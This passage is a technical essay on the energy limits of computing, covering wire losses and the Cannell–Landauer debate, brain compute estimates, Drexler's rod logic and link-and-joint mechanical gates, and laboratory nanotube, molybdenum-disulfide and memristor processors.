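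A wire and the metal around it form a capacitor. To send a 1, a chip raises the whole wire to its working voltage V, and each change between 0 and 1 turns ½CV² of energy into heat, where C is the capacitance. A good modern chip wire has a capacitance of about 0.15 picofarads per millimetre, so each change releases about 75 femtojoules per millimetre at one volt and 19 at half a volt. These figures are close to Cannell's, but the calculation does not use tiles or the wavelength of an electron. The fit that Cannell took as support for his model is therefore weak evidence for it.

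The two theories disagree about how far the energy lost in wires could fall. In the standard theory, the loss is proportional to the square of the voltage, and Byrnes pointed out that wires use a much higher voltage than they need. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably at room temperature, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the electrical noise in a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both because that is simpler. Using the lower voltage for the wires would reduce their losses by a factor of about 500,000.

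To do that, a chip would need either a tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. Researchers have proposed several, including a microscopic mechanical arm that carries hundreds of electron charges, so that a small voltage can move it. Byrnes thought the physics of at least some of them was sound, but he did not expect them in commercial chips soon.

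Another winner, known as spxtr, worked through the counterexample of a commercial coaxial cable. At 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, sending a billion bits a second along 100 metres of cable would take 10 watts. A one-volt signal in a typical 50-ohm cable carries only 0.02 watts, and a thick cable delivers enough of that for a receiver to read. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk in support of Cannell's view, wrote that the tile model "seems likely invalid". He called his assessment a layman's, but the cable is a strong argument against the model as a general law. About 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre is still a fair rule of thumb for wires on chips that run at about a volt.

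### Reading a trillion weights

Cannell put the distance from a large GPU to its memory at about 3 centimetres. At his figure of 100 femtojoules per millimetre, moving one bit that far takes 3 picojoules, so reading all 8 × 10^12 bits of the reference model's weights takes about 24 joules. The arithmetic for one token takes 2 joules, as worked out earlier. When the model serves one user, moving its weights therefore takes about 12 times as much energy as computing with them, even without counting the memory cells and the circuits at each end of the wire.

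Serving many users at once saves energy as well as time, because each reading of the model serves all of them. With 12 users, each token's share of the reading energy is 2 joules, the same as its arithmetic uses. With 50 users, the share falls to about half a joule and the total to about 2.5 joules, compared with 26 for a single user. But the machine has to read each user's working notes separately, because they differ. If each user's notes take up 10 gigabytes, reading them adds about a quarter of a joule per token, however many users there are.

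Better wires would therefore help some uses much more than others. Wires that used a tenth of the energy would reduce the total for one user from 26 joules to 4.4. With 50 users, and leaving out the notes, the total would fall only from 2.5 joules to about 2. Cannell made a similar point about a neural network the size of the brain. He estimated that holding it would take about a thousand GPUs, which could then run a thousand copies at once but could not run one copy a thousand times faster.

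Shorter wires would save energy even if the energy needed to move a bit one millimetre never fell. Reading the reference model's weights from memory 3 millimetres away would take 2.4 joules. The hypothetical molecular tape described earlier would hold them in a cube nine microns wide, and moving every bit nine microns would take about 0.007 joules, not counting the energy to run the tape. Cannell's own figures therefore allow for a large gain from molecular hardware, provided it can keep memory and processor that close together without overheating.

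Cannell estimated that the brain is probably about ten times wider than it strictly needs to be, but he doubted that it could be shrunk that far. A brain a tenth as wide with the same power would have to shed 100 times as much heat from each square centimetre. If it lost heat only by radiation, it would reach about 1,180 kelvin.

One critic in the discussion under DaemonicSigil's essay objected that brains and chips lose heat to a coolant by direct contact, and that shorter wires produce less heat. Halving the width of a device would halve the heat from its wires and quarter its surface, so each square centimetre would have to pass twice as much heat. But the heat would have half as far to travel to the surface, so the same temperature difference would move twice as much through each square centimetre. Cannell replied that a given amount of coolant can carry away only so much heat, so the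 smaller surface would still be a problem. The critic was not confident that the scaling would work in practice, but suggested that a colder coolant could make up for some of the difference. The blood around the brain is at most about 2.5 degrees cooler than the brain, while liquid nitrogen would be more than 200 degrees cooler.

### The narrower claim

Cannell told DaemonicSigil that his limits were for conventional computers, which include brains and all current chips. These computers erase bits as they go and lose the energy of each one. He accepted that reversible computers could eventually do better, and that he should say "limits for conventional computation" more consistently.

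He still thought the alternatives were far off. He argued that improving energy efficiency by another factor of a million would be like going from a 286, a 1980s processor, to a 2022 graphics card, which took 40 years. He described reversible computing as essentially the work of Frank and some graduate students. The test chips mentioned earlier make that description outdated, but none is a competitive processor.

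Optical links may be closer. A commenter cited a University of California, Berkeley, analysis describing a way to send a bit by light using about one femtojoule in total. By Cannell's figure, a wire uses that much energy to send a bit 10 microns, so light would save energy over any longer distance. Another participant guessed that about half of a chip's wiring was in links long enough to replace, so switching them to light would cut the energy used by wires by only about half.

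The two sides also still disagreed about the factor of 50 between one electronvolt and the Landauer limit. DaemonicSigil held that an advanced machine could recover the excess energy and still erase bits reliably. Cannell replied that a machine could reach the limit only by taking almost unlimited time and accepting errors half the time. In the bead experiment described earlier, the slowest erasures came within about a factor of two of the limit and most succeeded, which supports Cannell about time but not about errors. Those erasures took several seconds per bit, too slow for any computer, so the experiment does not show that a fast machine could recover the energy.

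### How much computing the brain does

Comparing the brain's efficiency with a chip's requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and examined how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a brain. One method, based on modeling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail, produced a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, his employer, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough.

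At 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, the brain would do the equivalent of 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 50 times the 10^12 used earlier for AI hardware in 2026. Across Carlsmith's range, the brain would be anywhere from half to 5,000 times as efficient as that hardware. Cannell thought the middle of the range was reasonable but the range itself was much too wide, and he criticised Carlsmith for leaving out the energy used by wires. A commenter on the prize results questioned the comparison itself, arguing that anyone can test a chip's FLOP/s by giving it pairs of numbers to multiply, but no such test exists for the operations of a synapse.

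Carlsmith also used the Landauer limit to set an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by the minimum energy needed to erase a bit shows that it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, or roughly 10^22. If replacing each erasure takes no more than one FLOP, a computer should not need more than about 10^22 FLOP/s to match the brain.

Three physicists and computer scientists told him that this was a reasonable way to get a bound. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel was very convinced of the limit on erasures and thought it very unlikely that replacing one erasure would take more than a FLOP. He expected the true amount of computing to be far below the bound, partly because most of the heat in the brain comes from keeping cells alive. David Wolpert was more cautious in Open Philanthropy's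 *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). He accepted the calculation as a first estimate but said a rigorous version would be a large research project, because the brain constantly takes in new information and is never in equilibrium. Frank also thought the bound reasonable in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020). He could not rule out nearly reversible processes in the brain that the calculation would miss, but he expected any such effect to be small.

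None of the three thought that nerve signals come close to the Landauer limit. Wolpert noted that the cell's protein-making machinery comes within about a factor of 100 of the limit, but he expected neurons to do much worse. Their views support Yudkowsky against the broad version of Cannell's claim but not against the narrower one, because Cannell measured the brain against what a conventional machine could do with reliable bits and ordinary wires.

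### Efficiency and takeoff

Byrnes pointed out in the discussion of the prize that even if Cannell is right about conventional hardware, a fast takeoff would remain possible, because an AI system can use much more power than a brain. A machine with a person's abilities that used 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost two dollars an hour, less than the minimum wage in many rich countries. Cannell replied that all the world's power, which he put at under 5 terawatts, could run only 250 million such machines. But he agreed that the supply of GPUs was by far the tighter limit at the time.

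Better software could also speed up takeoff on unchanged hardware. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the possible gain from software at about 13 orders of magnitude, though that estimate depends on guesses about future models. Cannell expected much less because he thought evolution had optimised the brain's learning methods as well as its hardware. He conceded that this argument was weaker than his argument about energy.

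## Paper designs for molecular computers

Several engineers have worked out on paper how a computer with moving parts a few atoms wide would run. The best-known design is Drexler's rod logic. He developed it in his 1991 MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, and presented it to a wider audience a year later in *Nanosystems*. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky supervised the thesis.

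The mechanical parts in rod logic are easier to understand and model than molecular electronics, so a designer can calculate what they would do without first building them. Freitas estimated that molecular electronics could switch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than molecular machinery, because electrons weigh so much less than atoms. If the calculations are right, the speed of rod logic is closer to the minimum for molecular computing than to the maximum.

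### How sliding rods compute

In rod logic, a rod's position represents a bit. Hackaday's *Rod Logic and Graphene* (2015) explains the simplest gate, an inverter, which consists of two rods that cross at right angles, each with a knob on it. While the input rod is at rest, the knobs miss each other, and the output rod can slide all the way. Pushing the input rod moves its knob into the path of the other, so the output rod stops early. An input of 1 therefore gives an output of 0, and vice versa.

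A rod that crosses two input rods can combine two bits. If each input rod blocks the crossing rod until the input rod moves to represent a 1, the crossing rod can slide only when both inputs are 1. If sliding counts as 0 and staying put counts as 1, this is a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers can build every other logic function from NAND gates.

A clock sets the input rods first and then pulls the output rod with a spring, so that a blocked rod stretches its spring instead of jamming the machine. The output rod can serve as an input to the next gate. Afterwards, the clock returns the rods in reverse order. The inputs are still in place when the output rod slides back, so this step erases no information, and the gate can use less energy than the Landauer limit.

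The registers, which hold bits from one cycle to the next, do erase information. In the version Freitas describes, a register is a tiny chamber with a ball on one side or the other of a barrier. The machine clears it much as in the bead experiment described earlier, except that a rod on a spring pushes the ball. Clearing the register turns about kT ln 2 of work into heat.

### Drexler's figures

Drexler's benchmark processor has a million gates, 100,000 rods and 10,000 registers in a cube 400 nanometres wide. A square of that width on IBM's newest chip would hold about 160 transistors. Drexler's processor runs at about one gigahertz, performs about a billion instructions a second and uses 60 nanowatts. Each instruction therefore uses 6 × 10^-17 joules, slightly less than Reilly and Lloyd's figure for one operation of a modern transistor.

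Each gate loses only 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, so the million gates together use 13 nanowatts. The registers probably account for most of the rest. If all 10,000 of them erase a bit in every cycle, they must use at least 29 nanowatts under the Landauer limit, nearly half of the total. Better bearings could therefore do little more than halve the processor's power use unless it also erased fewer bits. According to Freitas, Merkle suggested that nearly reversible operation with a slower clock could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold.

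Freitas rounds the design's performance to 10^16 instructions per second per watt. A cubic metre packed solid with these processors would run 10^28 instructions per second and give off 10^12 watts of heat.

### One litre of rod logic

One litre of these processors would run 10^25 instructions a second and draw a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If each instruction did the work of one FLOP, the machine would finish the reference training run in 50 seconds. The run would use 14 megawatt-hours, compared with about 140 gigawatt-hours on 2026 hardware.

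Removing the heat would be very hard. It would take 4 tonnes of water a second, warming by 60 degrees, to carry it away. In a cube ten centimetres wide, the water would have to move at 400 metres a second even if it filled the whole cross-section, leaving no room for the computer. Drexler's design pumps a refrigerant through branching channels at nearly the speed of sound. In *Nanosystems* he expected to remove about 100 kilowatts of heat from a cubic centimetre, a tenth of what a solid block of processors that size would give off. If a litre, which is harder to cool, could be cooled at the same rate per cubic centimetre, the machine could run 10^24 instructions a second and finish the training run in about eight minutes.

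Mechanical signals would also be too slow for exchanging data between processors. They travel at about the speed of sound, roughly 10,000 metres a second in diamond, so they would take 10,000 clock cycles to cross the litre. Light would cross it in a third of a nanosecond. The machine would therefore need electrical or optical connections between its processors. The figure of 10^28 instructions a second comes from dividing one processor's speed by its volume, so it leaves no space for those connections or for a large memory.

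### How much of the lead silicon has taken

AI hardware in 2026 performs about 10^12 FLOP per joule. At one instruction per FLOP, rod logic would be 10,000 times as efficient. A general-purpose processor also uses instructions to fetch numbers and store results, so ten instructions per FLOP may be more realistic, and rod logic would then be 1,000 times as efficient. Nvidia's B200 has a peak efficiency of 4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, and compared with that, the two ratios would fall to 2,500 and 250.

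The efficiency gap between silicon and rod logic was much wider when *Nanosystems* came out in 1992. According to Freitas, a typical desktop computer in 1998 performed only about 10^8 operations per second. If its processor drew 10 watts, it performed 10^7 operations per joule, and a 1992 machine was probably no better. By that estimate, rod logic would have been about a billion times as efficient as silicon. Silicon's efficiency has since improved by about five orders of magnitude, leaving a gap of about four.

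Part of silicon's gain came from specialisation, which designers of molecular computers could copy. AI chips use much of their area to multiply low-precision numbers. If 1,000 gates can multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a total, Drexler's million gates could perform 2,000 FLOP per cycle. With 40 register bits for each multiplier, the chip would use about 200 nanowatts and perform 10^19 FLOP per joule, not counting its memory. That would restore about three of the five lost orders of magnitude, if Drexler's energy figures are right.

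### Links and joints

In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018), Merkle, Freitas and colleagues replaced the sliding rods with stiff bars, called links, that turn on joints. Their design needs only these two kinds of part and avoids most sliding friction.

The design's basic mechanism is a parallelogram with a fixed base, whose two side links can lean over together. An extra link between the base and the top jams the parallelogram unless it has the same length and angle as the sides. A lock consists of two such parallelograms joined by one connecting link. At rest, all the side links and the connecting link are parallel, and either parallelogram can move. When one leans over, it tilts the connecting link, which then jams the other. If 0 means at rest and 1 means leaning over, the lock can be at (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1), but never (1,1).

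The second mechanism, a balance, resembles the beam of a pair of scales, with a joint at each end and one in the middle. When the clock pushes the middle joint, one end has to move, so if a lock holds one end still, the other moves.

A NAND gate combines locks and balances. Each bit has two links, one that moves for a 0 and one that moves for a 1. The inputs A and B first set the locks. The clock then pushes the main balance, and the movement passes through further balances along the path the locks leave open. That path ends at the output's 0 link if A and B are both 1, and at its 1 link otherwise.

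Merkle and colleagues also designed a Fredkin gate, a reversible gate with three inputs. The first input passes through unchanged, and if it is 1, the other two swap. Applying the gate twice restores the original inputs. For memory, they joined locks and balances into cells that pass a bit along as the clock moves through four phases. A chain of four cells stores one bit, and running the clock backwards moves the data back through the cells.

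The molecular version of a lock has 120,695 atoms and measures about 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres. Nearly 400 of Drexler's gates would fit in that space. Merkle and colleagues also assumed a clock speed of 100 megahertz, a tenth of Drexler's, so their design trades density and speed for lower losses.

The estimate of those losses comes from a 2017 simulation of a single molecular joint. Turning the joint by about one radian at 100 megahertz loses about 2.4 × 10^-27 joules to friction. A whole lock has several joints and loses about ten times as much, which is still less than 1/100,000 of the Landauer limit. As with reversible circuits, running at half the speed would halve the loss per operation.

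These figures cover only friction in the joints. The simulated rotor turned freely in its housing, but a rotor in a lock pulls on links, which could change its drag, and neighbouring rotors could add to that drag. The total also excludes the clock. Merkle and colleagues drew a set of cams that could produce the right clock signal, but gave no figure for the energy the cams would waste. Their patent, *Mechanical computing systems* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2020), excludes power sources, motors and clock generators from its definition of a computing system.

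### The figure of 10^21 FLOP/s per watt

Drexler's efficiency figure for molecular computers is 10^16 instructions per second per watt. *Nanosystems* also lists a compact parallel computer with a total speed of 10^15 million (10^21) instructions per second, alongside cooling for a system of about 10^5 watts. Dividing that speed by that power gives the same efficiency. Enthusiasts often credit molecular computers with 10^21 FLOP/s per watt, which is 100,000 times Drexler's figure. In *Nanosystems*, 10^21 is the computer's total speed, not its speed per watt.

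The early source that comes closest to giving a figure per watt is a newsgroup post, *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10^-24 joules* (Merkle, 1989). Merkle put the loss in rod logic at about 10^-21 joules per lock operation, at room temperature and 50 picoseconds per operation, which is about 10^21 lock operations per joule. He described a lock operation as roughly equivalent to a gate operation. One FLOP takes hundreds or thousands of gate operations, so reading his figure as FLOP overstates the efficiency by the same factor.

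The 2018 design could reach 10^21 FLOP per joule only under very favourable assumptions. Each FLOP could use only 10^-21 joules. That would cover the joint friction in about 40,000 lock operations, but it is only about a third of the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, so the machine could erase at most one bit for every three FLOP. Nearly all of its logic would have to be reversible, its clock could run no faster than about 100 megahertz, and the clock and power supply would have to waste almost no energy.

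### Noise in the rods

Heat makes every part of a machine jitter. A part held in place with stiffness s typically strays by the square root of kT/s, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The joints in the 2018 design have a sideways stiffness of about 13 newtons per metre, so at room temperature they would stray by about 0.018 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between bonded carbon atoms.

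Neither thermal noise nor quantum uncertainty rules out the rods in Drexler's design when they are stationary. A rod would have to stray by about 0.7 nanometres to cause an error. By the earlier estimate, a bit needs a barrier of about 68 kT to survive the reference training run without errors. A stiffness of 1.1 newtons per metre would provide that barrier, and a single carbon–carbon bond is hundreds of times stiffer. Quantum uncertainty is smaller still, blurring each rod's position by about a thousandth of a nanometre if the processor's mass of 10^-16 kilograms is divided equally among its rods.

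A moving rod is harder to control. According to the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, the same contact that slows a moving part also shakes it at random, so if Drexler underestimated the friction, he also underestimated the noise. With 1,000 times as much drag, his gates would use 13 microwatts, and the processor would run about 8 × 10^13 instructions per joule. At one instruction per FLOP, that is only 80 times as efficient as AI hardware in 2026. Calculation alone is unlikely to settle how much drag there would be, and nobody has a working rod-logic gate to measure.

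The link-and-joint figures have an even smaller margin for error. Merkle and colleagues calculated that the energy lost in an operation times its duration is about 10^-34 joule-seconds, almost equal to the reduced Planck constant. This breaks no physical law, because the quantum speed limit depends on the energy in the motion, not the energy lost. But with losses this small, quantum effects that a classical friction model ignores could matter as much as the friction.

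### Energy in the moving parts

In *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022) criticised earlier mechanical designs because their parts have to start and stop in every cycle and, at useful speeds, carry much more kinetic energy than kT. Unless the machine recovers that energy, it loses far more than kT per operation. Springs could store the energy, but Seet and colleagues doubted that they would work well. In ultra-high vacuum, the vibrating arm of an atomic force microscope loses between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its energy per radian of oscillation, and they expected logic gates to lose a larger fraction.

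For the 2018 lock, Merkle and colleagues assumed that half of the mass moves at up to 6.28 metres a second, which gives the lock a kinetic energy of about 4 kT. If the lock lost a ten-thousandth of that energy per radian, a full cycle would dissipate 1.1 × 10^-23 joules, more than 400 times the loss from joint friction. That is still about 250 times below the Landauer limit, but 10^-21 joules would then be enough for only about 90 lock operations, too few for a FLOP.

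Seet and colleagues proposed much lighter gates that stay close to thermal equilibrium. In their simulation, rotating electric dipoles outside the circuit drove the gates, and the surroundings had the viscosity of air. Even at 2.87 gigahertz, a gate's kinetic energy was at most 0.3 kT above its normal thermal level. A half-adder made from these gates, which adds two one-bit numbers, ran with few errors and close to the thermodynamic limits. Gates chained directly together made too many errors, so the circuit needed several external controls and signal boosters. The simulated parts were beads that did not represent any particular molecules.

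### Clocks, power and defects

Joint friction would be the largest loss in the 2018 lock only if the clock and any springs returned all but about one part in 740,000 of the kinetic energy in each cycle. According to the patent, a ratchet wastes more energy than a spring that the clock compresses and releases gradually, because the ratchet releases its stored energy suddenly when the catch snaps into place, which sets off vibrations. Loose parts can also waste energy, because the machine may have to spend energy putting them back in a known position.

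Seet and colleagues pointed out that even a simple control adds overhead, which is negligible only if one control drives many gates at once. Drexler's processor includes a flywheel to even out its energy supply, but a litre of rod logic would also have to distribute a gigawatt among about 1.6 × 10^16 processors and keep neighbouring ones synchronised.

Defects would also be a problem. A processor weighing 10^-16 kilograms has the mass of about 5 billion carbon atoms. If one atom in a billion were out of place, the average processor would have five defects. For 99 per cent of processors to be perfect, the factory could misplace only about one atom in 500 billion. Many misplaced atoms would do no harm, and designers could add spare parts. Even so, if one processor in a hundred failed, the litre would contain about 160 trillion faulty ones, and its software would have to work around them.

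### What larger mechanical gates have shown

Mechanical logic works at larger sizes. The German engineer Konrad Zuse completed a purely mechanical digital computer, the Z1, in 1938. In 1990, engineers at the University of Minnesota made NAND and NOR gates from sliding parts about 30 microns long, according to Freitas.

More recent examples use bending rather than sliding. *Mechanical computing* (Yasuda, Buskohl and colleagues, 2021) reviews devices that store a bit in a beam or folded sheet that snaps between two stable shapes. Such a device keeps its bit without power. Other researchers have linked vibrating units in series to form AND gates and in parallel to form OR gates.

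These devices confirm the logic but provide little evidence for the energy figures, which depend on friction between individual molecules. They also have far fewer gates than electronic devices. Merkle and colleagues calculated that a standard process for making microscopic machines could fit the equivalent of 2,200 transistors on a chip 2.8 centimetres square, about as many as Intel's 4004 processor had in 1971. Yasuda and colleagues argue that electronics displaced mechanical computing because it had more potential for miniaturisation and integration. They see mechanical computing mainly as an addition to electronics, for example in materials that sense and respond to their surroundings.

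### Whether anyone could build one

Merkle and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet built a working system of the kind they proposed at any scale, though they suggested demonstrating one with 3D-printed parts on a pegboard. Seet and colleagues wrote in 2022 that chemists could not yet make molecular gates like theirs efficiently. A later set of design notes, *rod logic*, explains how to model and simulate such machines but leaves the experiments to others. Building any of these designs in useful numbers would probably require atomically precise manufacturing, and scientists have argued for decades about whether that is possible.

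The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon whose molecules are hollow cages. In Scientific American in 2001, he argued that a machine could not build things atom by atom. To control a reaction, it would have to control all the atoms around the reaction site, and the "fingers" needed to hold them would not fit. The atoms would also stick to the fingers, and the machine would not be able to release them.

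Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In an exchange that Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003, he pointed to enzymes and to ribosomes, which make proteins in cells. Both assemble molecules without gripping every atom. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right place and let them react by ordinary chemistry. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes need water, and that water-based chemistry could not make steel or silicon chips. He asked what chemistry Drexler would use if he meant to work without water. Drexler answered that mechanical positioning would control which reactions occurred, as he had argued in *Nanosystems*.

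Drexler won the argument with Smalley about fingers, because ribosomes show that molecular machines can build to a plan. But ribosomes make soft chains that fold in water, not stiff diamond-like parts. Smalley's question about chemistry was fair, and only experiments could answer it fully.

*A Matter of Size* (2006), the US National Research Council's review of the national nanotechnology programme, concluded that theorists could calculate the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that molecular manufacturing systems might eventually achieve, but that nobody could predict them reliably. The review committee did not call molecular manufacturing impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. All the energy figures for rod logic and link logic are calculations of the kind the committee was unwilling to rely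 on.

Drexler defends such calculations on the grounds that they can show what physics permits long before anyone has the tools to build it. That is a reasonable argument for studying a design, but a design can obey physics and still be impossible to manufacture. Even a supporter's paper, *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, acknowledged that earlier proposals for combining many small fabricators or their products lacked the detail needed to judge their difficulty or usefulness.

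The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the programme that the council reviewed, had not tried to settle the question. The United States launched it in 2001 with a budget in the billions. A later edition of Drexler's *Engines of Creation* says that the initiative seemed from a distance to have adopted the book's vision, but that a closer look "showed a different reality". Drexler later helped write a 2007 roadmap that recommended starting with molecules chemists could already design, including DNA and proteins.

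## Nanoscale processors built in laboratories

Nobody has built a rod-logic computer, but several groups have made electronic processors, or parts of them, from nanoscale materials. For comparison, Nvidia's B200, a production AI chip, has about 200 billion silicon transistors and a clock speed of almost two gigahertz.

### A processor made of carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a cylinder one or two nanometres across. Most nanotubes are semiconductors, so a voltage on a nearby piece of metal, called the gate, can switch their current on and off. In *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors*, Hills, Lau and colleagues (2019) cited projections that nanotube chips could be about ten times as energy-efficient as silicon ones.

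RV16X-NANO is a 16-bit processor built with 14,702 carbon nanotube transistors. A nanotube computer from 2013 had 178 and could run a single instruction on a single bit. RV16X-NANO ran all 31 instructions of a standard set and printed "Hello, world! I am RV16XNano, made from CNTs."

The processor ran at 10 kilohertz because the test equipment could not sample its outputs any faster. Design software estimated its maximum speed at 1.19 megahertz, about 1,600 times slower than the B200. At 10 kilohertz it drew about a milliwatt, mostly through leakage. That is 10^-7 joules per clock cycle, about 100,000 times the energy AI hardware in 2026 uses for a whole FLOP. At the maximum speed, the same leakage would still use about 800 times as much energy per cycle as that hardware uses per FLOP.

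The tubes are nanoscale, but the transistors made from them are much larger. Each transistor contains about 700 tubes on average and takes up about 3,250 square microns of the chip. At this density, 200 billion transistors would cover about 650 square metres, the area of two and a half tennis courts. Physics World compared the processor's 1.5-micron scale with that of Intel's 80386, a silicon chip from 1985.

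Impurities were the hardest problem. About a third of the tubes in a typical batch are metallic, so a transistor's gate can't switch them off. A metallic tube leaks current and can make a logic gate give the wrong output. The best purification left one metallic tube in 10,000, so the processor's ten million tubes would have included about a thousand metallic ones, or one for every 15 transistors. Hills and colleagues calculated that a circuit with a million logic gates would need tubes 10,000 times purer.

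They solved the problem by changing the circuit. They found that a metallic tube did much more harm in some pairs of connected gates than in others. They measured 2,000 transistors and calculated how gates made from them would behave. When a NAND gate fed a NOR gate, only about 97 per cent of pairs had any margin against electrical noise, compared with more than 99.99 per cent when both gates were of the same type. They therefore avoided the vulnerable pairs, which increased energy use by up to 10 per cent, reduced speed by up to 10 per cent and increased area by up to 20 per cent.

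Nanotube circuits can also be built at low temperatures, which could matter more to AI than their efficiency. Hills and colleagues never heated the wafer above 325 °C, whereas making silicon transistors takes more than 1,000 °C, which would ruin any wires already in place. Chip-makers could therefore add nanotube circuits on top of finished wiring or memory, which would shorten the distance a model's weights travel.

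Bit-tech (2019) reported that the group had an agreement with DARPA, the American defence research agency, to bring its method to a commercial silicon plant. Max Shulaker, who led the work, said that nanotube chips would reach the market and that only the timing was in question. In 2020 the group made nanotube transistors in commercial plants. In 2024 researchers at Peking University described a small AI processor with about 3,000 nanotube transistors, fewer than RV16X-NANO had. No nanotube processor appears to have reached the market.

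### A processor three atoms thick

Molybdenum disulfide forms semiconducting sheets only three atoms thick. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai used it to make RV32-WUJI, a 32-bit processor with 5,900 transistors. The previous record for a chip of this kind was 115, according to China Daily's *Fudan team develops new kind of chips* (2025).

Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025) describes a test in which the processor added 25 to 1946 and then 53 to the result, running at one kilohertz and using 0.43 milliwatts. The processor handles numbers one bit at a time, so a 32-bit addition takes at least 32 cycles, and at that speed it could do about 30 additions a second. *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor on two-dimensional semiconductor platform* (Zhang and Li, 2025) gives a delay of 171 microseconds for the longest chain of gates, which limits the clock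 to less than six kilohertz.

| | RV16X-NANO | RV32-WUJI | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 14,702 | 5,900 | about 200 billion |
| Clock speed | 10 kHz | 1 kHz | almost 2 GHz |
| Power | 0.97 mW | 0.43 mW | about 1 kW |
| Chip area per transistor | 3,250 square microns | 6,100 square microns | about 0.008 square microns |

The Fudan researchers found that 99.92 per cent of their transistors worked, but only 7 per cent of registers with 1,152 transistors did. If transistors failed independently and nothing else went wrong, about 40 per cent of those registers should have worked. Faulty wiring or mismatched transistors must therefore have ruined many of the rest. The researchers blamed their laboratory's cleanroom and unstable tools, both of which an industrial plant could improve. Even with 99.92 per cent of transistors working, fewer than one processor in a hundred would have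 no faulty transistors. Each wafer held 24 processors, so there would be about one perfect processor for every five wafers.

The chip was designed for low power and cost rather than speed, for use in sensors and other small devices. It used only one of the two types of transistor in modern chips, so many of its gates drew current even when idle.

### Nanoribbons and single atoms

RV32-WUJI's transistors were three atoms thick but three microns long, and a dense chip needs transistors that are small in every direction. In *Scaling Nanoribbon Transistors with Monolayer Transition Metal Dichalcogenides*, Peña, Persson and colleagues (2025) cut sheets of molybdenum disulfide, tungsten disulfide and tungsten diselenide into ribbons as narrow as 25 nanometres. Their study appeared in Nature Nanotechnology in June 2026.

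The ribbons tend to peel off during manufacture because only weak forces hold them to the surface. Peña and colleagues left a pad 1.5 microns wide at each end as an anchor, and more than 85 per cent of ribbons down to 60 nanometres wide then survived. Anchors so much wider than the ribbons would waste most of the space on a dense chip, and the researchers accepted that industry would need another method.

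Narrow ribbons carried about as much current for their width as wide ones, so edge damage was not the main limit. The tungsten disulfide ribbons carried 420 microamps per micron of width at one volt, more than 100 times as much as earlier ribbons of that material, and were off when the gate had no voltage. Some of the molybdenum disulfide ribbons carried more current but stayed on, which would waste power in a processor.

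These were single transistors, so they had no clock speed and ran no program. Eric Pop, one of the researchers, said in Chalmers University of Technology's *Extremely thin transistors bring future energy-efficient chips a step closer* that the materials were not "ready to replace silicon tomorrow". According to Peña and colleagues, industry roadmaps project their use in chips in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

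Single-atom transistors are smaller still. In 2012 a group led by Michelle Simmons at the University of New South Wales placed one phosphorus atom in silicon using a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose tip can remove individual atoms from a surface. Current passed between two electrodes through the phosphorus atom. The transistor worked only near absolute zero. Freeing a phosphorus atom's spare electron in silicon takes about 0.045 electronvolts, less than twice the thermal energy kT at room temperature, so the electron escapes at that temperature.

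The experiment shows that one atom can act as a switch, but the electrodes and wires around it take up far more room than the atom. A microscope that placed one atom a second would also need more than 6,000 years to make as many transistors as the B200 has.

### Memristors, and what noise does to them

When current hardware serves one user, moving the reference model's weights to the processor takes about 12 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Memristor arrays avoid moving the weights by multiplying inside the memory. A memristor is a tiny resistor whose resistance changes under a strong enough voltage and then keeps its new value without power.

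The array is a grid of wires with a memristor at every crossing. It multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights in four steps:

1. The chip sets each memristor's conductance, G, to represent one weight.
2. It applies a voltage, V, to each row to represent one input.
3. Each memristor passes a current of G × V, which is the product of its weight and its input.
4. The currents in each column add together, so the total current is the sum of the products.

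An array with 256 rows and 256 columns can do 65,536 multiplications at once this way. The chip must then convert each column's current into a digital number, which uses part of the energy saved.

The weakness of this method is noise. Changing a memristor's resistance usually means moving atoms inside it, and they never end up in quite the same arrangement twice. The resistance can also drift over time and flicker during reading. Suppose each weight has a random error a tenth as large as a typical weight. In a column of n memristors, the combined error grows as √n. If the weights are a random mix of positive and negative, the typical result also grows as √n, so the error stays at about a tenth of the typical result whether the column has 100 memristors or 10,000.

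Noise also limits how much one memristor can store. If its random error is 1 per cent of its range, and levels must be 6 per cent of the range apart to be read reliably, it can store about 17 levels, or 4 bits. That is half the 8 bits the reference model uses for each weight.

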